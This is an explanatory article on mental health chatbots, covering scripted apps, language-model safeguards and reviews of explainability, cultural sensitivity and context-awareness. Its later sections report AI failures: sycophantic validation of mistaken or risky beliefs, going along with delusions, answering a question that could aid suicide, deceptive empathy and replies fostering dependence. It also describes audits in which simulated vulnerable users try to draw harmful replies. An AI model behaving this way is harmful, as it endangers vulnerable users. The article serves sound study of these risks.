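# Explainability, cultural sensitivity and context-awareness in mental health chatbots

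## Mental health chatbots and how they produce their replies

A mental health chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with a person about their mental health. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose and include exercises and safeguards. Many people instead use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT to talk about problems like a panic attack or a divorce, and this definition includes those chatbots too. Researchers who review the field repeatedly ask that these systems explain themselves, suit the user's culture, and take account of the user's situation and the whole conversation. The difficulty of meeting each requirement depends a good deal on how the program produces its replies, and the method has changed twice since 1966.

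### ELIZA and the scripted apps

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program that scans a typed sentence from left to right for keywords. Each keyword has templates, and each template has recipes for a reply. For example, in the sentence "It seems that you hate me", the template that matches "you" followed by "me" cuts the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The recipe drops the first part, puts "What makes you think I" in front of the third and adds "you". The program prints "What makes you think I hate you", and it would do the same with any other verb, because nothing in the procedure depends on what "hate" means. When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints either a remark that would fit anything or a reply it made from an earlier sentence.

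The only serious ELIZA scripts in 1966 imitated a Rogerian therapist, who mainly reflects the client's own words back. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without appearing odd. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the reply has a purpose and so supplies the understanding behind it. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on how people and machines converse, and that the program became famous as a chatbot by accident. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) recounts that Weizenbaum was disturbed when users credited the program with real understanding and empathy.

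Half a century later, companies put a more elaborate version of the same idea on phones and used it to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that works on the links between what people think, do and feel. In cognitive restructuring, a therapist might help a client notice the thought "I always fail", look at the evidence for it and find a more accurate one. In behavioural activation, the two might plan a few activities likely to bring back some pleasure or sense of achievement. CBT suits software because much of it consists of step-by-step exercises. Woebot, a chatbot that offered both techniques, launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

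*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes the early Woebot as a decision tree, a fixed set of branching paths that was the same for everyone. The user tapped suggested answers or, at certain points, typed freely, and software used the typed text to pick the next branch. On the first day, the bot told users that it was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person.

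To measure whether it helped, the researchers used the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire common in this field. It has nine questions about the past two weeks, on topics including low mood, loss of interest, sleep, tiredness and thoughts of death or self-harm. The person scores each from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), giving a total between 0 and 27. Conventionally, 5 to 9 is mild, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe, and 20 or more severe. The PHQ-9 is a screening tool, so a high score is a reason for further assessment, and a clinician still has to make the diagnosis.

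The trial randomised 70 students to two weeks of Woebot or to an ebook about depression. At the end, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9 and the ebook group 13.7, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Anxiety did not differ between the groups. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The trial was short and unblinded, 31% of the ebook group dropped out compared with 9% of the Woebot group, and co-author Alison Darcy founded the company behind Woebot.

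Wysa, the other well-known app of this generation, worked in a similar way. *An Empathy-Driven, Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent (Wysa) for Digital Mental Well-Being* (Inkster, Sarda and Subramanian, 2018) describes conversational pathways that varied with the user's messages and a scientific advisory board that approved all the content. Later evidence on the app is mixed. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, a randomised trial among people waiting for talking therapy in London, found nearly the same average change in depression with the app (2.62) as without it (2.59). But only 76 people took part and 30 dropped out, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

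### What a script allows someone to check

When a chatbot follows a script, a clinician can read every line it can say, remove whatever is wrong, and trace each branch to see what leads to each reply. The chatbot's behaviour is also repeatable. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that Weizenbaum's original code, restored after some sixty years and running the 1966 script, reproduced the published conversation in all but two places.

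This kind of checking establishes that every line is acceptable, but a line that an advisory board has approved can still be a poor answer to what a user has just typed. Wysa's developers had to build a separate detector for users who objected to a reply with complaints like "That's not what I said".

### How a language model forms a reply

A language model has no list of replies. It is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a "token", usually a word or part of a word). The program draws one token, more or less at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

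P(reply) = P(token 1 | text so far) × P(token 2 | text so far, token 1) × …

If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes a reply of 50 tokens, there are 100,000 to the power of 50 possible replies, a 1 followed by 250 zeros. Nearly all of them are gibberish and have almost no chance of appearing, but there are still far more sensible ones than anyone could read. Developers can switch off the random draw so that the same input gives much the same output, but the benefit is limited because users can type anything and a small change of wording can change the answer.

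Developers of a generative chatbot have to test it by sampling its replies, which can miss undesired behaviour. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 purpose-built systems, including a generative version of Woebot. Before the trial, Woebot's developers tested it with up to 42 invented user personas and found no violations of their rules. During the trial, they recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but none had serious consequences.

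The "text so far" in the formula has a maximum length, called the context window. This text includes the developer's instructions, the conversation up to this point, any notes or documents that the surrounding program has added, and the reply as it grows. The model keeps no record of the user between replies, so the program sends the conversation again with every new message. If a conversation outgrows the window, the program has to drop or summarise something, usually the oldest messages, and this may remove a bereavement that the user mentioned on the first evening. Current windows can hold whole books, so this is rare within a single conversation. A new conversation, however, starts empty unless the program has saved notes from earlier ones and adds them.

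### Fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval

Developers have three common ways of steering a language model towards mental health work, and they often combine them.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which makes it more likely to produce similar text. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 systems, 12 of which used fine-tuning. Therabot's developers fine-tuned two openly available models on expert-curated CBT transcripts. The amount of training material varies widely. The Chinese system Psy-LLM was trained on 56,000 question-and-answer pairs as well as text from the web, while VCounselor used 80 annotated counselling cases.

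In prompting, the developer leaves the model unchanged and places instructions written in ordinary language in the context window ahead of the conversation. HopeBot, for example, ran on an unmodified GPT-3.5 with a prompt that set out the order of the PHQ-9 questions and the scoring rules, and discouraged the model from leaving the script. Prompting is inexpensive and anyone can do it. But an instruction only changes how likely each reply is, and HopeBot still answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance.

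In retrieval, the program searches a library compiled by experts and places the passages it finds in the model's context window. The generative Woebot answered from its library where it could and used the model only where the library fell short. TeaBot, a system for questioning distorted thoughts, could decline to answer when its confidence in a match was too low. Clinicians can read the library in advance, as they could a script, but not the model's rephrasing of it.

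### Who uses which kind

A purpose-built chatbot is designed to deliver a mental health intervention, with its own content and safeguards. It may run on a script, a language model, or both. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is made for any topic. The distinction matters for interpreting the evidence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) points out that reviews of chatbots as treatments mostly cover specialised tools or supervised use, whereas much of the reported harm involves people using general-purpose chatbots on their own.

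Most people who use chatbots for their mental health use general-purpose ones. The Independent reported that 37% of 2,000 people polled for the charity Mental Health UK had used an AI chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Of those users, 66% had turned to general-purpose chatbots and 29% to specialised ones like Wysa or Woebot, according to Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. That is roughly 24% and 11% of everyone polled.

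These numbers may be somewhat high. In the same poll, 37% said they would not consider using AI for their mental health in future, and *Why are we turning to AI for mental health support?* (Gifford, 2026) cites a YouGov survey in which 59% of UK adults said they would never use a chatbot to talk about their mental health. "Wellbeing" is a broad word, and some people may answer yes to a question about it even if they would not say they had discussed their mental health with a machine.

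American surveys disagree in much the same way. In October 2025, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49 for *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, and 35.2% reported using AI for mental health support at least weekly. But in February 2026, only about one in five adults under 30 said they ever got emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Pew's figure is the safer one for young adults, because Ueda and colleagues recruited from a commercial online panel and warn that their sample is not nationally representative. It is also consistent with RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), which found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 used them for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier.

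Some headline figures are shares of AI users, which makes them look larger than shares of all adults would. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support or other help with mental health. Among those in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

The app for Woebot, the best-known purpose-built chatbot, closed at the end of June 2025. Darcy told STAT that the cause was the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements for marketing authorisation, and that the agency had offered no guidance on how to test products built on language models (Aguilar, 2025).

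### Escalation

Any chatbot that people use in this way will sometimes receive messages from someone in danger. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The figure comes from the company's own classifiers, but even a much smaller share would be many people.

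Escalation is the move from ordinary conversation to a safety response, such as asking directly about risk, giving the number of a crisis line, or bringing in a human. In a scripted chatbot, it is another branch of the script. Participants in the 2017 Woebot trial who reported suicidal thoughts automatically received helpline numbers. With a language model, developers can rely on the model itself to respond well, or they can run a separate detector over the user's messages that switches to a fixed, pre-written reply. Either way, the system has to recognise when to escalate, but people in distress often don't say so directly and may mention only that they are tired.

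### One exchange

Suppose a user writes, "I'm tired all the time. I lost my job in March." The chatbot replies, "I'm sorry, that sounds hard. Try going to bed at the same time every night, and set yourself one small goal for tomorrow." The advice is harmless and would suit almost anybody.

A reply with an explanation would also ask whether the user still enjoys anything and explain why: tiredness after a loss can be part of depression, though it has other causes too. A culturally sensitive reply would ask what the tiredness is like and what losing the job has meant at home, since people in some communities describe despair as exhaustion, and this user may be one of them. A context-aware reply would drop the advice about a regular bedtime, because the user wrote twenty messages earlier that the new baby wakes every two hours.

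## What reviews say these chatbots need

Much of the case for explainability, cultural sensitivity and context-awareness comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers use a fixed procedure to find, select and summarise studies. Five recent reviews cover mental health chatbots or closely related systems. Olisaeloka and colleagues examined the safety of generative chatbots built for mental health. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers language models built or adapted for counselling. *It’s Not Only Attention We Need* (Bucher, Egger and colleagues, 2025) covers almost any use of language models in mental health care, including diagnosis and staff training. *Symmetric Therapeutic Frameworks and Ethical Dimensions in AI-Based Mental Health Chatbots (2020–2025)* (2025) covers therapeutic methods, design and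 cultural adaptation, and includes scripted chatbots. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about software that screens social media posts for signs of illness.

| Review | Covers work up to | Records found | Studies included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olisaeloka and colleagues | July 2025 | 1,899 | 21 |
| Cho and colleagues | May 2025 | 1,593 | 20 |
| Bucher and colleagues | April 2025 | 807 | 55 |
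| *Symmetric Therapeutic Frameworks* | March 2025 | 1,126 | 25 |
| Chen and colleagues | No date given | 304 | 92 |

The reviews by Olisaeloka and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues cover similar subjects, and their searches ended two months apart, but they have only two studies in common. This small overlap explains why Cho and colleagues report no registered randomised trials among their 20 studies, while five of the 21 studies in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review are randomised trials. Cho and colleagues' finding does not hold for the field as a whole.

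Both reviews also leave out general-purpose chatbots, the kind most people use. Most of the systems they cover ran on older models (GPT-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or open models from the same years), so a failure they describe may no longer occur in a current chatbot.

### Findings, gaps and recommendations

When reviewers write that chatbots lack something, they can mean three different things. They may mean that a chatbot did badly in a test, as HopeBot did with simulated suicidal messages. They may mean that the studies don't mention a feature, which is weaker evidence because developers may have built it without writing about it. Olisaeloka and colleagues warn that commercial companies may have safeguards that no published paper describes. Reviewers may also be making a recommendation, which can be sensible without any test behind it, such as Cho and colleagues' advice that studies should emphasise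 cultural sensitivity.

Reviewers sometimes treat a gap in a study's sample as a finding about the chatbot. *Symmetric Therapeutic Frameworks* discusses Tessa, a scripted chatbot for preventing eating disorders among American college women. The results section notes that researchers tested Tessa on a mostly White group, which "raises questions" about whether it would suit others. The discussion section then describes Tessa's approach as "less effective culturally", although the review cites no comparison between cultural groups.

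This review warrants more caution than the others. Its example search string includes the phrase "systematic review", which is an odd way to look for original studies, and it included work from Jordan, Brazil and Malawi only after peer reviewers objected that the Global South was underrepresented.

### The safeguards developers report

Olisaeloka and colleagues give the fullest account of what developers do to keep purpose-built chatbots safe. Most of it concerns the language model itself, which developers steered mainly by fine-tuning and, in nine of the 21 systems, by prompting. Fewer developers supplemented the model with other software or people.

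Systems with these extra layers include Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot for depression and anxiety, and Clare R, a German one that talks by voice and text. VCounselor, also Chinese, simulates a counselling session. ExpandXR uses AI characters in augmented reality to let first responders with post-traumatic stress disorder practise situations they find frightening.

| Safeguard | How it works | Examples |
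|---|---|---|
| Check on the user's message | Software looks for signs of risk before the chatbot answers | Woebot, Therabot, Emohaa, Clare R |
| Check on the draft reply | Software looks for harmful text before the user sees it | Woebot, Clare R |
| Fixed reply on risky topics | The program bypasses the language model and prints prepared text with crisis lines | A personalised assistant tested in Belgium |
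| Blocked access | The app stops further use and directs the user to crisis services | Clare R |
| Staff review of flagged content | Moderators read what the software has picked out | Emohaa, Clare R |
| Supervision of every reply | Clinicians or trained counsellors watch and can step in | Therabot, VCounselor |
| Clinician control of the session | A therapist adjusts the difficulty or ends the exercise | ExpandXR |

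Each of these has a drawback. Clare R's developers deliberately set its filter to flag too much, so it misses fewer dangerous messages but gives the moderators more harmless ones to read. Blocking access keeps an unsuitable chatbot away from someone in crisis, but it also takes away what that person was using, and the review contains no data on which effect is larger.

Supervising every reply is the most thorough safeguard and the hardest to sustain. Therabot was tested under clinician supervision, and clinicians had to correct it 13 times during the trial, for instance when it gave inappropriate medical advice. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could review every message in a service with many users, and suggest using software to flag risky conversations for people to read. This would depend on the software's accuracy, which most of the studies did not report.

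Most of the other studies described no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. Crisis plans were often limited too. The most common plan was to direct users to a helpline or emergency service, and several studies offered only a general instruction to seek help elsewhere. Such advice may not achieve much. Bucher and colleagues cite evidence that only about half of the people whom a language model advises to see a professional do so. They also cite a test in which 22 of 25 applications resumed the conversation after the user ignored this advice.

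Developers did more before launch, when clinicians or other experts helped design most of the systems, usually by choosing training material or judging sample replies. Developers consulted future users less often, but there are good examples, such as MindTalker, a voice chatbot for people with early dementia. Its team went through eleven versions with experts and users before settling on one, and advised users to have a relative or carer with them when they first set it up.

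Researchers also reduced risk by excluding some people from their trials. Five studies excluded people because of suicidal thoughts, and Therabot's trial also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. This is a reasonable way to protect participants, but it means the trials provide the least evidence about the people for whom a chatbot's mistake would be most dangerous.

### How much is known about failures

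The documented failures are few and varied. They include HopeBot's reassurance, Therabot's medical advice, and ComPeer's citation of articles that do not exist. ComPeer is a peer-support chatbot for stressed students in China, and its developers had used a prompting method partly to prevent such fabrications.

The short list of reported crises and failures is not very reassuring, because few studies tracked them formally. Only two of the 21 studies, the trials of Woebot and Therabot, reported a formal process for recording adverse events, and none defined what would count as one. Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that some crises and failures most likely went unnoticed.

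This also weakens one of the review's conclusions, that systems with several layers of protection appeared to "consistently outperform" simpler ones. No study in the review ran the same chatbot with and without its safety layers and counted the harmful replies. The most visible failures came from chatbots that relied mainly on prompting, but HopeBot's developers had tested it on invented users, some of whom sent suicidal messages. Failures found by this kind of testing would not show up in chatbots that were not tested in the same way.

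The chatbot Limbic Care supports patients between group therapy sessions in Britain's National Health Service. It combines GPT-4 with software that interprets messages, detects emotions and helps keep the conversation safe. In an early evaluation, clinicians rated the version with this software higher than the version without it on overall performance and on therapeutic alliance, the working bond between a patient and whoever is helping them. The result is useful, but it is based on clinicians' opinions and doesn't show how often either version said something harmful.

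### One message through Woebot's filters

The generative version of Woebot had the most complete set of protections in the review. As Olisaeloka and colleagues describe it, a message passed through these steps:

1. A classifier, meaning a program that sorts text into categories, read the user's message. It filtered out inappropriate requests and picked up concerning language, in which case the user received helplines and other crisis resources.
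2. If the message passed, the software searched Woebot's own library of educational material for an answer.
3. Where the library did not fully answer the query, the software sent it to a fine-tuned language model with additional safety instructions, and the model drafted a reply.
4. A group of further classifiers checked the draft for hate, sexual violence and language about self-harm.
5. The user saw the reply only if it passed these checks.

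Checking the user's message first can identify a person in danger before the model answers, and checking the draft afterwards can catch a harmful reply to a message that looked innocent. But both checks depend on classifiers, which make mistakes. If a user hints at suicide in words that the first classifier doesn't recognise, and the model answers with cheerful advice about exercise, the last classifiers will find nothing in the reply to flag.

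The same is true of less dangerous mistakes. A risk classifier would probably let through the user's message, "I'm tired all the time. I lost my job in March." The library might well contain a passage about sleep, and a reply recommending a regular bedtime contains no hate, violence or self-harm. It would pass every check and still be useless to someone whose baby wakes every two hours. Filters for text that should never appear miss failures of explanation, cultural fit and context because those failures occur in replies that would be fine for somebody else.

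Woebot's developers ran a two-week randomised trial comparing a generative version of the chatbot with a rule-based one. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which version. The trial measured satisfaction, engagement, working alliance and safety. Because the generative version had all of its protections in place, the trial could not isolate the effect of any one of them.

### What they report about explanation

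The reviews identify gaps in explainability and make recommendations, but none measures a deficit in a chatbot's replies. Cho and colleagues write, without giving a number, that many counselling systems rely on "black-box" models, whose inner workings nobody can readily inspect, and have no explicit way of explaining their output. Bucher and colleagues write that research on explainability in mental health care is scarce. *Symmetric Therapeutic Frameworks* notes that the design of Leora, an Australian chatbot, includes explainability, but that this has not been tested empirically.

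Bucher and colleagues suggest prompting a model to disclose its reasoning, marking statements that it may have made up, and showing sources. Developers could add all three to a chatbot now, but they serve different purposes. For example, a source helps a user check a claim about a drug's side effects, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot has just asked whether she still enjoys seeing her friends.

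Chen and colleagues write the most about explanation, but very little of it concerns conversations. They describe systems that label a social media post as showing depression or suicide risk and pick out the words that support the label, or summarise the reasons in ordinary language. These explanations could help a clinician or researcher who has to check thousands of labels. But the person who wrote the post usually doesn't read the explanation, so success at this task is poor evidence that chatbots can explain themselves to their users.

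### What they report about culture

The reviews agree more closely on cultural sensitivity, mostly about how little it has been studied. None of the 20 studies that Cho and colleagues reviewed examined whether a system worked across cultures or treated ethnic or regional groups fairly. Olisaeloka and colleagues found only a few studies that adapted a chatbot to a culture or evaluated it in diverse populations. According to Bucher and colleagues, most papers group users by diagnosis alone and ignore differences such as age, gender and culture.

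Bucher and colleagues say that most of the studies they reviewed took place in English-speaking countries, but of the 21 studies in Olisaeloka and colleagues, five come from China and others from Kenya, Kyrgyzstan, Malaysia and Peru. The field lacks comparison. If researchers test a Chinese-language chatbot only on Chinese students, it may suit them very well, but the test can't show how much of this is due to culture, or whether the chatbot would suit an older farmer in the same country.

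Building a chatbot for a particular country does not guarantee that it suits people there. Wellness Buddy was intended for Kenyan university students, but its developers used publicly available conversations without adapting them, and added synthetic ones.

*Symmetric Therapeutic Frameworks* discusses culture at greater length than the other reviews. Most of the studies it covers had no standard measure of cultural sensitivity, which makes them hard to compare. Developers also seem to have relied largely on their own assumptions about local customs. Few papers explain whether focus groups or future users shaped the design. A Korean chatbot called Luda Lee is a partial exception, but the researchers analysed users' comments only after they had built it. The review recommends involving users and local clinicians from the start, but it does not compare chatbots designed with and without users'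 involvement.

Culture and personal circumstances are hard to separate. Bucher and colleagues describe a survey of LGBTQ+ people who used chatbots for their wellbeing, in which some worried about chatbots advising people who face homophobia at work to quit their jobs. Whether that is good advice depends on local attitudes and laws, and on whether the person can afford to leave.

### What they report about context

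Reviews use "context" to mean different things. Bucher and colleagues divide the design of a system into three layers. The model layer covers which language model the developers choose, how they customise it and what kind of task it performs. The interface layer covers where people use the system, whether they type or speak, and whether it appears as a tool, a therapist or a companion. The situation layer covers who is using the system, for what purpose and at what stage of care, such as a patient waiting for a first appointment or a therapist writing notes.

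For the situation layer, they recommend supervision by clinicians, a plan for harmful output and training for users. They also want more systems that connect the patient with professionals or family, since nearly all the studies involved a single user. These are sensible proposals for organising care, but they don't address whether a chatbot remembers a user's earlier messages.

Cho and colleagues report that most systems followed predefined conversational structures and that few used the person's history, mood or behaviour to tailor a reply. They also found that some models could not keep a dialogue coherent over several turns, especially when a message was ambiguous or showed distress. *Symmetric Therapeutic Frameworks* likewise lists poor coherence and poor long-term memory among the problems of chatbots built on language models.

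Based on these reports, context-awareness is slightly better supported than the other two requirements, because it is the only one the reviewers describe chatbots failing to meet. However, neither review reports how often the failures happened, and newer models may do better. Cultural sensitivity comes second, with a well-documented gap and a little experimental evidence, and explainability has the least support.

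### Whether meeting a requirement helps patients

None of the five reviews shows that meeting any of the three requirements improves patients' outcomes. To show this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to two versions of a chatbot that differ only in the feature in question, then compare their symptoms or another outcome that matters to patients, such as whether they stay in treatment.

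Only four of the 55 papers reviewed by Bucher and colleagues measured effects on people, and only two of those four included patients with a diagnosis. Of the rest, 37 tested technical feasibility and 14 were reviews, opinion pieces or surveys. In one of the two patient studies, 13 adults with diabetes used a chatbot as a motivational coach. They said they felt supported, but the researchers found no significant change in their measurements.

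The largest of the four had more than 15,000 participants, who used a language model to help them restructure negative thoughts. Emotional intensity fell for 67% of them, and 65% said the tool helped them overcome the thought. These results are encouraging for the exercise, but the study didn't test explanation, culture or context.

Many developers did not measure effects on users. In 11 of the 20 studies in Cho and colleagues, they scored replies with automatic measures of wording, some of which count how many words and phrases a reply shares with a reference answer. Such a count can give a good reply a low score, for example when the reply asks about the user's baby but the reference answer recommends a regular bedtime.

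Cho and colleagues count three studies that used psychological instruments, but that count overstates the evidence about patients. One study, Mello, tested the model itself for empathy and emotional intelligence and had no human evaluation. Another compared its chatbot's conversations with diagnostic criteria. Only the third, HealMe, had users rate their own mood before and after a session.

*Symmetric Therapeutic Frameworks* describes clinical results for Vitalk, a scripted, culturally adapted chatbot in Brazil. Stress, anxiety and low mood fell among more than 3,600 users, and those who used it more improved more. The review attributes the improvement partly to cultural tailoring, but reports no comparison with an untailored version. The link between use and improvement may also exist because people who were already feeling better found it easier to keep using the chatbot.

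The closest thing to a proper test of cultural adaptation is a Malaysian study of CareBot, a chatbot for stress at work. It was an ablation study, in which researchers remove a component to see what difference it makes, and it examined how cultural adaptation and emotion detection affected users' experience. Bucher and colleagues report that tailoring the chatbot to Malaysians improved engagement and experience. The study also looked at stress, but Olisaeloka and colleagues list user experience as the outcome for cultural adaptation. The study excluded anyone with severe depression or active suicidal thoughts.

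The randomised trial of the Belgian assistant comes closest to testing context-awareness. The assistant adapted its tone and content to the user's personality and kept what it had learned about the person in a "brain box" that the user could edit. The researchers tested whether personalisation affected people's bond with the chatbot and their intention to use it. Each participant had a single session, so the trial could not test whether remembering someone over weeks makes them feel better.

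None of the five reviews describes an experiment, even one measuring only user satisfaction, in which a mental health chatbot explained its questions and advice to some users and gave others the same questions and advice without explanation.

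## What goes wrong in therapy-like conversation

Most of the known failures of purpose-built chatbots were found in small or supervised studies. Researchers have tested general-purpose models much harder, usually by inventing a user who says something a therapist would handle with care, and then grading the reply. These tests have found stigma, breaches of professional standards, encouragement of harmful plans, bad replies in a crisis, support for delusions, and replies that invite emotional dependence. It is much less clear how often these failures happen with real users, or how much harm they do.

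### Stigma and professional standards

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, met guidelines written for therapists. To look for stigma, the researchers gave each model short descriptions of people with conditions such as depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, then asked questions such as how willing it would be to work closely with the person. The answers showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. Newer and larger models showed no less stigma.

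This is indirect evidence, since a model that picks "unwilling" on a questionnaire might still reply kindly to a user who mentions the diagnosis. In a second experiment, closer to real use, the researchers sent the models messages that hinted at suicidal thoughts, delusions, mania and other symptoms. In one, a user who had just lost a job asked a factual question whose answer could help someone end their life, and some models answered it. Models also went along with delusions. Human therapists replied appropriately to the same kind of message 93% of the time, much more often than the models did.

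Iftikhar and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, looked at whole sessions. Over 18 months they worked with three licensed psychologists and seven trained peer counsellors, and analysed 137 sessions with models that had instructions to provide CBT. In 110 of these, the peer counsellors played the client themselves. The researchers compared the models' behaviour with professional codes of conduct and found 15 kinds of violation, which they sorted into five groups:

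- lack of contextual adaptation, such as generic advice that ignores the person's background
- poor therapeutic collaboration, such as lecturing the client or steering the session
- deceptive empathy, where phrases like "I understand" suggest a bond that does not exist
- unfair discrimination, including cultural and religious bias
- poor handling of safety and crises

Advising the parent of a newborn to keep a regular bedtime belongs in the first group. The study is good evidence that these violations happen even when a developer has told the model to follow an established therapy. But it was qualitative and involved a small group of practitioners, so it can't be used to estimate how common each violation is.

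### Sycophancy

Several of these failures stem from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and validate users even when they are mistaken or at risk. Training probably explains much of this tendency. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further on people's judgements of which reply is better, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

Therapists validate people too, but a good therapist can accept a feeling without accepting the belief behind it. A therapist can reasonably tell someone who thinks the neighbours are spying on them that this sounds frightening, but not that they are right to be suspicious.

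In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic replies more highly, which gives companies an incentive to keep models sycophantic. The experiments measured judgements and intentions, not symptoms. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on the mental health harms of chatbots and found no research on how sycophancy affects users' symptoms.

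*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible cycle in which replies that would help most people reinforce a particular person's illness. A user with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) asks whether a door handle has contaminated them, and the chatbot says no. The user feels better for a while, learns that asking brings relief, and asks again. For someone in a manic episode, the harmful reply is enthusiasm about a plan that leaves no time for sleep. For someone with depression, it may be agreement that withdrawing from friends is understandable, though none of these replies would look alarming on its own.

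### SIM-VAIL

The fullest test of this idea is SIM-VAIL, which the same team published in *Nature Medicine* as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). One language model simulates a vulnerable user and tries to get a harmful reply from the chatbot under test, and another model grades the conversation.

Three psychiatrists wrote the user profiles. Each combines one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment, meaning a strong fear of abandonment) with one of six aims. The user may want:

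- agreement with a distorted belief
- permission or help for something risky
- reassurance that makes it easier to avoid a fear
- closeness to the chatbot
- confirmation that a symptom is nothing to worry about
- admiration for an extreme state, such as mania

The instructions forbade the simulated user from asking directly for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime.

That gives 30 profiles. The researchers ran each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns (a turn is one message and its reply). The grading model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 aspects of behaviour, and the analysis focused on 13 related to mental health. These include reinforcing false beliefs, supporting risky actions, encouraging dependence, playing down symptoms and giving inappropriate medical advice. The main measure was an overall score for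 "concerning behaviour".

Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. They were also high when users wanted the chatbot to admire an extreme state or to be close to them, and low when users mainly wanted reassurance. The combination of condition and aim also mattered. Users with OCD usually received fairly safe replies, except when they sought dependence or help with a risky plan. Scores were lower for healthy simulated users with the same six aims. Concern also tended to rise as conversations went on.

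#### Which models did better

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, which is almost the lowest possible. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 was worst. The other six were Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 70B. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All five companies have released stronger models since, so the ranking is a poor guide to which chatbot to use today. But the improvement between versions suggests that developers can fix much of the problem.

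Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, but favouritism may have helped it, because it also played the user and another Claude model did the grading. When the researchers repeated its test with GPT-5 in both roles, its score rose to 1.9. They say this rules out favouritism as the explanation for its lead. The result is reassuring, but GPT-5's own score of 3.02 came from the original test, with a different simulated user and grader, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. In a separate check, models gave their own replies lower concern scores than other models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably the safest of the nine models, but it is hard to say by how much.

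#### Whether clinicians agree with the grades

To validate the automated grades, 27 doctors rated 375 single exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the reply. Their ratings correlated with the automated grades at 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. When two doctors rated the same exchange, their ratings correlated at only 0.41. The automated grades matched a doctor's ratings slightly better than another doctor's ratings did, which is some support for the grades, but the doctors' agreement with each other was a low standard to beat. Only ten of the doctors reported a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team graded a third of the conversations, each as a whole, and those grades matched the automated ones considerably better.

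The doctors did find the simulated users believable. They rated 80% of the exchanges as either broadly plausible or genuine.

#### Changing a single message

In two further experiments, the researchers found the first reply that scored 7 or more in each of 482 conversations. In the first experiment, they rewrote the user's preceding message to put less pressure on the chatbot, and the new reply was much safer. In the second, they left the user's message unchanged and replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one. Later replies also improved, and the benefit lasted for at least five turns.

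The second result is more useful because developers can change what a chatbot writes but not what users do. But the lasting improvement was small, about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, and one good reply does not stop a determined user from pushing again.

#### Is there a trade-off with dependence?

Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that a developer who reduces overt harm by making a chatbot more empathetic could also make users more dependent on it. They did not test this.

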